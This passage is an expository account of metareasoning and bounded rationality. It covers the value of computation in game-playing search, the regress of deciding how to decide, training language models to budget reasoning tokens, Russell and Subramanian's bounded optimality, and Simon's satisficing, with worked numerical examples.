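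For example, suppose move A is worth 0.50 and move B is estimated at 0.40. Two separate computations will each raise or lower B's estimate by 0.09, with equal probability. After either computation alone, B's estimate would be 0.49 or 0.31, and the program would still choose A. It therefore assigns no benefit to either computation and stops. But two favourable results would raise B's estimate to 0.58. The best plan is to run one computation and then run the other only if the first raises B's estimate. If each computation reduces the final payoff by 0.005, this plan yields an average net gain of 0.0125.

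Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. Whenever it calls for another computation, the best possible policy would also continue. They also prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. If the program in the first example could learn B's value only through many small computations, each of which reduces utility by 0.001, it should run no more than 75 on average.

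There may be no such limit on deliberation in an individual case. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. The agent can learn which by simulating the second action. Whenever the simulated successes and failures balance, the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start, so if a simulation was worth running at the start, another is worth running now. The agent will eventually stop, but by then the time spent simulating may outweigh the benefit of choosing well.

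### Early tests in Othello and Go

Russell and Wefald tested their program, MGSS*, at the board game Othello. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that searches to a fixed depth but skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions. Russell and Wefald report that MGSS* beat alpha-beta soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

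Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013), a follow-up that dates from around 1990 but was posted online later, gives more detailed figures. The improved program, MGSS2, examined an opponent's replies one at a time and stopped once further replies were not worth examining. Russell adjusted its cost of time so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta, and started the games from random positions.

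| Alpha-beta's search depth | Wins, MGSS2 to alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 to 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 to 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about one-sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are too few to establish which program played better, and Russell called the results preliminary. The position count also excludes the time MGSS2 spent estimating what each computation was worth.

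Hay and colleagues ran larger tests two decades later. Go programs of the time often estimated a move's value by simulating many games after it. They chose which moves to simulate with rules designed for bandit problems, in which a gambler decides which slot machines to play. The gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues therefore argued that bandit rules simulated weak-looking moves too rarely. The rules also didn't specify when to stop simulating.

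Hay and colleagues first tested an agent that chose among 25 actions with unknown chances of success and could simulate any of them, with a penalty for each simulation. They proposed a "blinkered" policy, which can plan any number of further simulations but only of one action at a time. Over 1,000 trials at each of a wide range of penalties, it lost less than every rival, counting both the penalties and the shortfall from the best action. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

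Hay and colleagues modified the Go program Pachi to choose simulations of its next move by estimating their value, but kept the bandit rule for later moves in each line. The modified version stopped simulating when the estimate fell below a threshold. It played 1,000 games against the original at each setting on a 9 × 9 board, and both versions could save unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified version won 64 per cent of games. Its advantage was largest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early leads to bad moves when simulations are scarce and saves little of value when they are plentiful. Hay and colleagues found the threshold by trial, and the version of Pachi they used was strong but not the strongest. Go programs have changed completely since then, but the result shows that a rough estimate of a computation's value could improve a good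 program.

### Deciding how to decide

In all these programs, the researchers decided how the program would estimate the value of thinking. An agent that had to make this decision for itself would face a regress:

1. Working out the best action takes time, and time is costly.
2. The agent should therefore choose how to deliberate, weighing a better action against the cost of finding it.
3. Working out the best way to deliberate also takes time.
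4. The agent should therefore choose how to make that choice as well, and the same reasoning applies at every further level.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with saving for retirement. A person can pick a sum to save this year, pick a method for choosing the sum, or think about how to pick a method. Each larger problem seems to describe the person's situation more completely than the one before, so there is no obvious place to stop.

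These extra levels of reasoning can cancel the benefit of thinking. In the example of moves A and B, a computation that uses up 0.05 of utility leaves a net gain of 0.025. If deciding whether to run it uses up another 0.03, the program ends up with 0.495 on average and would have done better to play A immediately. But finding that out would have taken further computation. For an agent choosing between one known and one uncertain action, Hay and colleagues show that the time needed to compute the best simulation policy grows with the square of 1/c, where c is the utility lost per simulation. If c falls to a tenth of its value, computing the policy may take a hundred times as long.

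The economist Barton Lipman asked whether a theory of limited rationality can avoid the regress. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing better takes time and effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that they choose their methods of deciding perfectly. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) imagines a choice between $100 and a prize that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent doesn't know whether the number is prime, so Lipman lets it regard both answers as possible, even though one is logically impossible, and treats computing as a way to eliminate possibilities.

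Lipman then enlarges the agent's set of options in stages. The first set contains only the two actions. The second adds ways of investigating the number, such as using a calculator. The agent may be unsure how well these work, so the third adds ways of investigating them, and so on. Lipman looks for a set that already contains every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

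Going through stages 1, 2, 3 and so on without end is generally not enough. An agent could follow a procedure that uses a computation from stage 1, then one from stage 2, and so on without end, and no numbered stage contains this procedure. Lipman therefore continues the construction with transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count beyond an infinite sequence. He proves that the set eventually stops growing if there is a limit to how much a single computation can reveal. At that point the agent takes the option that seems best to it, and this assumption no longer contradicts its limits.

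The agent does not have to think through infinitely many levels, because the theorist does the construction. But Lipman's proof doesn't show how to build the complete set, and it takes the agent's view of its options as given, even if that view is mistaken. Thorstad doubts that these enormous sets describe the problems limited agents face. Each level takes much more computation to solve than the one below, while the benefit of adding levels soon shrinks. Lipman shows that a theory of limited rationality can be consistent, but not how long an engineer should let a program think.

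Russell's answer is to optimise the design of the agent instead of each decision. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent seeking the best result for a single decision could hardly justify a suboptimal series of computations, however much computation it took to find the best one. A designer can instead compare whole programs by how well they perform over many decisions, counting all their thinking time. A program that follows a crude rule, such as "search for three minutes and then move", may perform best because applying the rule takes almost no time. In the interview *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017), Russell adds that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best.

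This ends the regress for the agent, which only has to run its program. The designer's time is limited too, and finding the best program may be very hard. Still, the designer does the work once, while the program may make millions of decisions.

People may also rely on rules that they do not recalculate each time. In his talk *Humans* (2019), the psychologist Tom Griffiths gives the example of someone judging a risk who has time to imagine only a few outcomes. If they imagine ten, with likelier outcomes coming to mind proportionally more often, they will miss a one-in-a-hundred disaster about 90 per cent of the time. Griffiths argues that it is better to give extra weight to outcomes with extreme consequences, even though this makes people overestimate the chance of a shark attack.

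A good general rule can still give a bad answer in a particular case. Thorstad uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would prevent such mistakes but take too much effort. Thorstad concludes that an occasional mistake is no evidence against a person's way of deciding when to check. He also argues that answers should be assessed separately from the procedures that produce them, and that an answer is not rational just because a rational procedure produced it.

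### Language models that choose how much to reason

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token takes computing time. Users can sometimes set a reasoning budget, which limits how many tokens the model may use to reason. But a fixed limit allows as much reasoning for a simple sum as for a difficult proof.

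De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied Russell and Wefald's value of computation to this problem. They scored a chain of reasoning z, written in response to question x with correct answer y, by

R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.01 (an invented value) and a chain of 50 tokens raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, the benefit from the first two terms is 1.39, and subtracting the token penalty of 0.5 gives a score of 0.89. If the same number of tokens raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.95, the benefit is 0.05 and the score is −0.45, so the model would have done better to answer directly.

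De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models on 4,096 questions about science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. For each question, a model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers kept those that scored above the average of the four, trained the model on them and repeated the process for five rounds. They compared this method, called RaM, with prompting and with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on chains with correct answers, whatever their length. The table gives results averaged over the four subjects.

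| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Direct answer | 33.5 | 0 |
| | Prompted to reason | 34.8 | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
| | RaM | 50.1 | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Direct answer | 45.8 | 0 |
| | Prompted to reason | 56.4 | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| | RaM | 63.5 | 146 |

RaM used 23 per cent fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32 per cent fewer on the larger one. Its lead in accuracy is less certain, because the margins of error overlap, at nearly two points either way. The smaller model also reasoned needlessly when prompted to reason, writing 262 tokens per question for a gain of 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

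A model could save tokens by reasoning less about everything, so De Sabbata and colleagues checked whether the savings depended on difficulty. They counted a question as easy if the model got it right when prompted to answer directly. With RaM, the smaller model's reasoning was up to 50.3 per cent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones. Meta's own instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to reason from a huge number of examples, varied the length of their reasoning much less. The test is imperfect because a lucky guess can make a hard question count as easy.

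The training also deals with the regress in the way Russell proposed. Scoring a chain requires the correct answer, which the model does not have when a user asks a question, so it cannot calculate the value of further reasoning and relies on habits it acquired in training. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) cites RaM as evidence that the theory can work in modern language models, but notes that the method improves a model's existing reasoning without adding a component to monitor it.

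Both Llama models are small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest reasoning models. The score also omits part of what Good's definition requires. De Sabbata and colleagues chose γ to put the penalty for extra tokens and the benefit of reasoning on a similar scale, and they counted every correct answer as equally important. A user asking about a drug dose would gladly wait for a thousand more tokens to avoid an error, while someone settling a pub quiz might not, but the model learns to make the same trade-off between length and accuracy for both.

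## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

If a designer chooses the agent's program in advance, the agent avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. In the late 1980s, AI researchers began to treat this choice of program as the standard of rationality, which they called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run does better on average in the environments it is designed for.

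Eric Horvitz introduced bounded optimality in a 1987 paper. On his web page *Bounded optimality*, he explains that the designer must specify which parts of the agent can be changed, and that different constraints define different classes of bounded optimality. For example, a designer who can only adjust a chess program's time limit has a different problem from one who can rewrite the program. Furcy reports that Russell and Wefald wanted to redefine AI as the design of bounded-optimal agents.

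### Why there is always a best program

Russell and Subramanian gave the idea its mathematical form. In the notation they use for perfect rationality, where Agent(l, M) is the agent function of program l on machine M and V is its expected utility, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax_l V(Agent(l, M))

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run. Unlike the search for f_opt, this one covers only programs that run on M, so the machine can always do what the definition requires.

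A best program must exist because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian consider a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits. It can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, but each one has some expected score under tournament rules, and a finite list of scores always has a highest one. An infinite set of programs might have no best member. For example, if the nth program scored 1 − 1/n, every program would score lower than the next. If several programs tie for the highest score, each is bounded-optimal.

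In his 2017 interview, Russell says he was looking for a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution". He also makes the stronger claim that for a bounded system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense". Telling an agent to do what it should doesn't help if it cannot calculate what that is, so one can only ask which program would do best on average.

That claim seems too strong. After a game, a more powerful computer may show that a program's 23rd move gave up a winning position. The move was a mistake, even if every program of the same size that avoids it plays worse in other positions. Thorstad separates answers from the procedures that produce them, which lets us judge the move to be bad and the program to be the right one to run.

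### Three procedures and an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian proved their first results for a very simple machine. It faces a series of separate decisions and has a stock of ready-made procedures for making them. Each procedure has a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward from taking the action it recommends. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

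Their example has three procedures, named here for their speed:

| Procedure | Quality | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 5 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 |

If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. With six seconds, that is the middle procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. If the loss is 0.05 per second, the slow procedure is best, with a net value of 0.35.

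Running a list of procedures in sequence becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine receives a signal when it arrives. If the machine runs all three procedures from fastest to slowest, the quick one finishes after 2 seconds and the middle one after 7, but the slow one would finish after 14, which is always too late. If the deadline falls in the first 2 seconds, the machine has no advice to use. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, when the machine has the quick procedure's advice, worth 0.2. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, when the machine has the middle procedure's advice, worth 0.5. The program's value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

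Russell and Subramanian calculate only this value, but their formula also gives the values of the other programs, and of every program on a machine twice as fast.

| Program | Value on the original machine | Value at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, middle | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick, slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Middle, slow | 0.25 | 0.455 |
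| Quick, middle, slow | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The best procedure to run alone is the middle one on the original machine and the slow one at double speed. A designer who kept running only the middle procedure after the upgrade would lose 0.08 on every decision.

The program that runs the middle procedure and then the slow one ties for best at both speeds. This is a coincidence, since each procedure has exactly 0.1 of quality for every second it takes on the original machine. If the middle procedure's quality were 0.48 instead of 0.5, no program would be best at both speeds. The original machine should then run quick followed by middle, for a value of 0.244. The faster machine should run the slow procedure, either alone or after the quick one, for 0.455. Middle followed by slow would have lower values on both machines, 0.24 and 0.448 respectively.

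### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has finished, it must act on whatever answer it has. A real sorter of the time used a single neural network on a chip, and they asked whether a sequence of networks would do better.

They gave the simulated machine 40 networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that takes t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability

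p = 1 − e^(−0.9t)

which is 59 per cent after one second, 83 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. Beyond about six seconds, extra time adds almost nothing. A correctly sorted letter has a utility of 1 and a misdirected one 0. The machine can also reject a letter immediately, which is at least as good as sending it to the wrong bin.

The machine could run any selection of networks in any order. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always a best sequence that runs them from lowest quality to highest, since a worse answer is no use once a better one is ready. That still leaves 2^40 sequences, about a trillion, but a program can build up the best one step by step. For each network and each possible finishing time, it records the value of the best sequence that ends with that network at that time, using the values already recorded for shorter sequences. With these 40 networks,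 this takes on the order of a million steps.

The simulation compared four strategies:

- the best sequence of networks;
- the best single network;
- the network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, which finishes in time about half the time;
- the network that finishes in time for 90 per cent of letters.

The best sequence and the best single network both reached their peak performance at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence gained about 7 per cent more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. The 90 per cent strategy did badly when letters arrived every three seconds or faster, but matched the best single network when the gaps averaged more than four seconds. The 50 per cent strategy matched the best single network only when letters arrived very quickly, and was far worse once the average gap exceeded five seconds.

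A sequence helps because it gives the machine a fallback answer. If the machine runs only a five-second network and the next letter arrives after three seconds, it has no answer and must reject the current letter. If it runs the one-second network first, it has a usable answer after one second, though this delays the better answer by a second. When letters arrived slowly, most of the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them.

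Russell and Subramanian also kept the average gap at 20 seconds and changed how much the individual gaps varied. The sequence's performance hardly changed, but its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became less predictable. They suggest that an agent in a realistic environment should likewise have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

The 7 per cent figure depends on the accuracy curve, which Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured on trained networks. The designer in the simulation also knew exactly how the gaps between letters varied. The advantage of a fallback generalises more easily than the size of the gain, because it follows from not knowing when the deadline will come.

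### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the hardware. A slightly faster processor or a little more memory can make a different program best, so a proof for one machine may not hold for another. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors. They care whether sorting n names takes time proportional to n² or to n log n, but not whether one program takes twice as long as another for every n.

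Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l obtains on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that runs k times as fast. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀. In other words, once the environments are complex enough, the program needs only a faster machine, by some fixed factor, to do at least as well in the worst case as any program on the original machine. Another version of the definition uses average performance instead of the worst case.

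Sorting a list of n names is a simple example. If the best program takes n log₂ n steps and another takes three times as many, a machine three times as fast makes up the difference for every n. A program that takes n² steps needs a machine about 100 times as fast to match the best program on a thousand names, and about 50,000 times as fast on a million. The required speed keeps growing with n, so no fixed k is enough. Russell and Subramanian prove that for ordinary problems like this one, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, the asymptotically bounded-optimal programs are exactly those that complexity theorists call optimal.

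The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because extra time would not always make sense. The programs themselves determine when they stop, and the environment keeps changing while they run. For example, a designer can give a taxi a faster computer but cannot postpone its arrival at a junction.

The definition of asymptotic bounded optimality puts no limit on k, so a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long could satisfy the average-case version with k = 10^50. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the result would be unsatisfactory if k were enormous. A proof that a program meets the definition is therefore useful to an engineer only if it also shows that k is small.

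### One program for every kind of deadline

Under this looser standard, a designer doesn't need to know how the value of an action changes with time. Russell and Subramanian construct universal programs, which remain asymptotically bounded-optimal however that value changes, as long as the actions keep the same order of preference. A universal program runs a series of programs, each designed for a fixed deadline twice as long as the one before. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein had used the same method in 1991 for programs that might have to stop at an unknown time.

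With the three procedures of the earlier example, the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. No procedure can finish in 1 second. The quick one is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one for 8. The universal program therefore runs the quick procedure twice and then the slow one. The repetition wastes time, but on a machine four times as fast the program has the quick answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow one after 2.75. The program designed for the uncertain deadline, which runs quick and then middle, needs 2 seconds on the original machine for its first answer and 7 for its second. At any given time, the universal program on the faster machine therefore has an answer at least as good.

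A factor of four is enough because the deadlines double. If a specially designed program acts at time t, one of the deadlines in the series is at least t but less than 2t. The deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than 4t, so a machine four times as fast completes that part of the series before t. If the component programs need a faster machine to match the best ones, the required factor increases accordingly.

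In the example, the universal program on the faster machine has a value of about 0.55, against 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of that difference comes from the hardware. The best program designed for the faster machine and this deadline would obtain about 0.58, so the designer loses only about 0.03 by not knowing how the deadline varied. Russell and Subramanian found a similar advantage in the mail sorter. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program sorted more letters, more accurately, than the specially designed sequences did on the original machine, at every arrival rate they tried.

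A universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can run until the signal arrives. If instead the result is worth less the longer it takes, nothing in the series shows when running another procedure stops being worthwhile, so the designer must set a target quality at which the program stops.

Universal programs can also serve as parts of a larger system. A taxi, for example, might use one program to interpret its camera images and another to plan with the result. The designer would have to divide the available time between the two programs. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that a computer can find the best division quickly if the parts form a tree in which each part has a limited number of branches. The designer can then build the same kind of doubling series for the whole system.

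### Who finds the best program?

A best program is guaranteed to exist, but the guarantee does not identify it. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. Even comparing two programs takes many games. If every game is a win or a loss and each program wins about half, each must play around 20,000 games before a difference of one percentage point exceeds twice its standard error. Comparing every program this way would be impossible, because the number of programs has 20 million digits.

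The difficulty appears even on the simple machine with ready-made procedures. John Binder showed in 1994 that a method that can only look up the probability of a deadline one moment at a time may need exponentially many lookups to find the best sequence. The step-by-step method for the mail sorter avoids this problem because its total run time, in whole seconds, is short.

In the interview, Russell replies that researchers can start with a very restricted machine and a restricted environment, find the best program there, and then extend the result. He and Subramanian followed this plan, but they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve once there were many more programs to choose from.

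They also show that a learning algorithm can do part of the work. For each possible run time, the algorithm learns one procedure from past decisions and estimates its quality. It does not have to assume anything about the form of the correct answer. The designer then arranges the learned procedures in whatever sequence looks best. Suppose each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same run time, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth. Then the finished program falls short of l_opt by at most

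ε + 2ε_q

The estimation error counts twice because the designer may underrate the best available sequence and overrate the one chosen. For example, if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. Learning from a limited number of examples can fail, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The theorem replaces the search for l_opt with a much easier task, but only for this machine. It also assumes that the designer knows the run times and how the deadline varies, and that some algorithm can learn good procedures of the required kind. De Sabbata and colleagues' language models similarly learned from scored examples how long to reason, but no theorem limits how far those models fall short of the best program for their hardware.

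The learner can also use more resources than the agent. In a 1997 paper on rationality and intelligence, Russell distinguished building the agent offline, before it starts work, from letting it rebuild itself online. An offline designer may use a large computer for months to produce a program for a small one. An agent that rebuilds itself can adapt to its environment, but the rebuilding uses time and memory that it needs for its decisions. If such an agent's program is too small for everything the agent has to deal with, Russell and Subramanian expect that the agent will never settle on one best design and will have to keep rewriting its program as it becomes obsolete.

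### What the designer must already know

The designer has to supply the utility function and the probability of each environment in the definition of V. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the problem the designer is trying to solve, and the program need not represent the function.

The best program can perform poorly if the assumed probabilities are wrong. In the three-procedure example, running the middle procedure alone ties for best with running the quick procedure first, assuming the deadline falls between 0 and 10 seconds. If the deadline actually falls between 0 and 4 seconds, the middle procedure never finishes and obtains nothing, but running the quick procedure first still obtains 0.1. Because the two programs tie under the original assumption, bounded optimality gives the designer no reason to choose the safer one.

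A universal program is a partial answer, because its designer does not have to know how the deadline varies. But building one still requires good programs for each fixed deadline, and the designer must know which actions are better than others. The probabilities may also change as the agent works. Russell and Subramanian assume in their learning results that each new decision comes from the same distribution as the previous ones, but they call this assumption too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change what it encounters later. The calculation also leaves out any possibility that the designer has not thought of.

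Getting the utility function wrong is worse, because a better search for the best program then makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong objective. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again may well be running the best program for its designer's measure. Russell does not claim in the interview that bounded optimality solves this problem. He describes the main risk from AI as highly competent machines pursuing objectives whose solutions people turn out not to want. Bounded optimality defines competence, so a system can meet the definition and still present that risk.

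### Whether the best program explains intelligence

A bounded-optimal program does not have to be intelligent in any ordinary sense. If the only environment is one game of chess against an opponent who always makes the same replies, the best program could be a memorised list of winning moves. The two-square vacuum cleaner's one-line rule is arguably bounded-optimal for its small world too. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose characterising AI as the study of bounded optimality, particularly for complex environments and reasonably powerful computers. They add that this proposal "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

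In complex environments, the best program may be impossible to understand. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who discussed how a philosophy department chooses its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. They argue that researchers should therefore study how learning approaches the best design, and which broad kinds of design do best, more than the final program. They speculate that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs will stay much the same over a wide range of machines. The exceptions would be machines so small that any change to them alters the best design, and machines so powerful that they can calculate the classically optimal decision.

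In game theory, a limit on the players can explain why they cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If players without limits know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. Betrayal is best in the last round, so there is nothing to gain by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an equilibrium exists in which they cooperate in almost every round. Russell and Subramanian count this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with the limit on memory instead of speed.

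In a 2016 update of his 1997 paper, Russell maintained that bounded optimality is closer than perfect rationality to the informal idea of intelligence, and that it narrows the gap between theory and practice. In the interview he notes that many researchers now reinterpret human errors as the output of a program well designed for the brain's limited hardware. But he says one can show this "if you make enough assumptions". A theorist who could freely choose the hardware, environments and utility function could show almost any behaviour to be optimal. Such an explanation is convincing only if evidence other than the behaviour itself supports the assumptions.

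## Simon's bounded rationality: satisficing or optimising under constraints

Bounded optimality still means choosing the best option, but the options are programs instead of actions. Forty years before Russell and Subramanian's paper, Herbert Simon suggested that a limited agent need not look for the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with rational behaviour that suits the information and computing power people and animals actually have. He later called this bounded rationality.

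Simon noted that the economic theory requires an agent to foresee every possible outcome of its actions, give each outcome a definite payoff, rank all the payoffs consistently and, usually, attach probabilities to the outcomes. He pointed out that this leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences". He saw no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in any complex choice.

### Good enough instead of best

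Simon's main simplification was to give outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price. Simon called this dividing line the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology. The agent looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes the first one it finds.

Under this rule, an automated taxi whose passenger has a train to catch in 40 minutes should choose the side streets, which always take 35 minutes, because the motorway might take 60. The taxi doesn't need to know how likely a jam is, but this also makes the rule crude. The taxi would avoid the motorway even if it jammed only once in a million trips and otherwise took 20 minutes.

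Simon thought chess players choose many of their moves this way. A player finds a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then checks the opponent's replies. If one of them spoils the plan, the player tries another move. Simon tested the procedure on two middle-game positions. There are about 10^24 possible sequences of eight moves by each side, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. This was a rough estimate, and he noted that the reduction depends on how many winning positions a player can recognise as won.

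One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, and so may never get to choose between the two. Rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory can also be a fair approximation when extra money matters little beyond a certain point.

The method extends to several goals at once. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and pleasantness can set a minimum for each, without deciding how much salary would make up for a bad climate.

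### Aspirations that rise and fall

A fixed aspiration level may be impossible to reach, or so low that almost anything passes. Simon therefore proposed that it should rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarise his basic model in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets it, and take that option.
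3. If none does within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and search again.

An agent can also respond to failure by looking for options it had not considered. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to accept the choices he offered and tried to invent safer ones. Simon described agents that widen their search rather than lower their aspirations as more persistent. He conceded that one could calculate the best degree of persistence if payoffs and search costs were on a single scale, but argued that the agent generally doesn't know those costs.

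Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in a follow-up paper of 1956, which dealt with the environment in which a simple agent lives. He imagined an animal that needs only food. It wanders at random until it sees some, then goes straight to it. A proportion p of places have food, d paths lead on from each place, and the animal can see v moves ahead and survive H moves without eating. Each move brings d^v new places into view, so the chance that it starves before its next meal is

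(1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

Suppose one place in 1,000 has food, three paths lead on from each place, and the animal can go 100 moves between meals (the numbers are invented). If it can see two moves ahead, it has a 41 per cent chance of starving. Seeing three moves ahead reduces the chance to 7 per cent, and seeing four reduces it to 0.04 per cent. If food were ten times as common, the chance would be even lower than 0.04 per cent for an animal that sees only two moves ahead. Judging whether the animal's simple rule is good therefore requires knowing both how far it can see and what its surroundings are like. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

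### The best place to stop

It is less clear than it sounds that these are different things. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and finding each buyer costs 2. If the seller holds out for at least t, the average accepted offer is (100 + t)/2 and the average number of buyers is 100/(100 − t). The expected net return is therefore

(100 + t)/2 − 2 × 100/(100 − t)

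The average net return is largest when t is 80. The seller then sees five buyers on average, spends 10 on the search and sells for an average of 90, for a net return of 80. If the seller already has an offer of exactly 80, the next buyer has a one-in-five chance of offering more, and a better offer would be 10 higher on average. The expected gain from seeing that buyer is therefore 2, which equals the cost.

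This seller takes the first offer that meets a preset level, as a satisficer does, and also maximises the expected return. Simon himself used the sale of a house in his 1955 appendix to show the general result that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected value of refusing and carrying on. Artinger and colleagues note that optimal search often takes the form of satisficing. In a classic puzzle, an employer sees candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by rejecting about the first 37 per cent and then taking the first who is better than all of them.

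Lowering one's aspirations can be optimal too. Suppose searching is free, but the seller gets one offer a day and must sell within three days. On the last day the seller must accept whatever offer comes, which is worth 50 on average. The seller should therefore accept only offers of at least 50 on the second day and at least 62.5 on the first.

So satisficing and optimising agents can both use a stopping level, fixed or falling, but they differ in how they arrive at it. Simon's house seller needs almost complete information about the chances of every future offer to calculate the best price, but needs none of it to apply that price. Simon suggested that a seller without this information would start high, watch the offers and adjust the price gradually, "without ever making probability calculations".

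The two methods can give very different results when the seller is wrong about the market. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 60. A seller who holds out for 80 will never sell and will keep paying 2 for each new buyer. A seller who starts at 80 but drops the price by 10 after each refusal will sell to about the sixth buyer.

| Rule | Net return, offers from 0 to 100 | Net return, offers from 0 to 60 |
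|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 48 | 28 |
| Hold out for 80 | 80 | Never sells |
| Start at 80, drop by 10 after each refusal | 74.3 | 34.6 |
| Best fixed price for the actual range | 80 | 44.5 |

The flexible seller gives up about 6 if offers do go up to 100, and in return avoids an endless search if they don't.

An optimiser can answer that the seller's mistake was being certain about the range. A seller who had given the lower range a 10 per cent chance would be about 95 per cent sure of it after ten offers below 60, and could then lower the price. This is a good answer if the seller has thought of the lower range in advance and can do the calculation. Simon's seller does not need to do either, but has to decide how fast to lower the price, and the idea of satisficing does not determine the speed. Dropping the price after every fifth refusal, for example, would yield 79 in the wider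 market and only 13 in the narrower one.

### How people search

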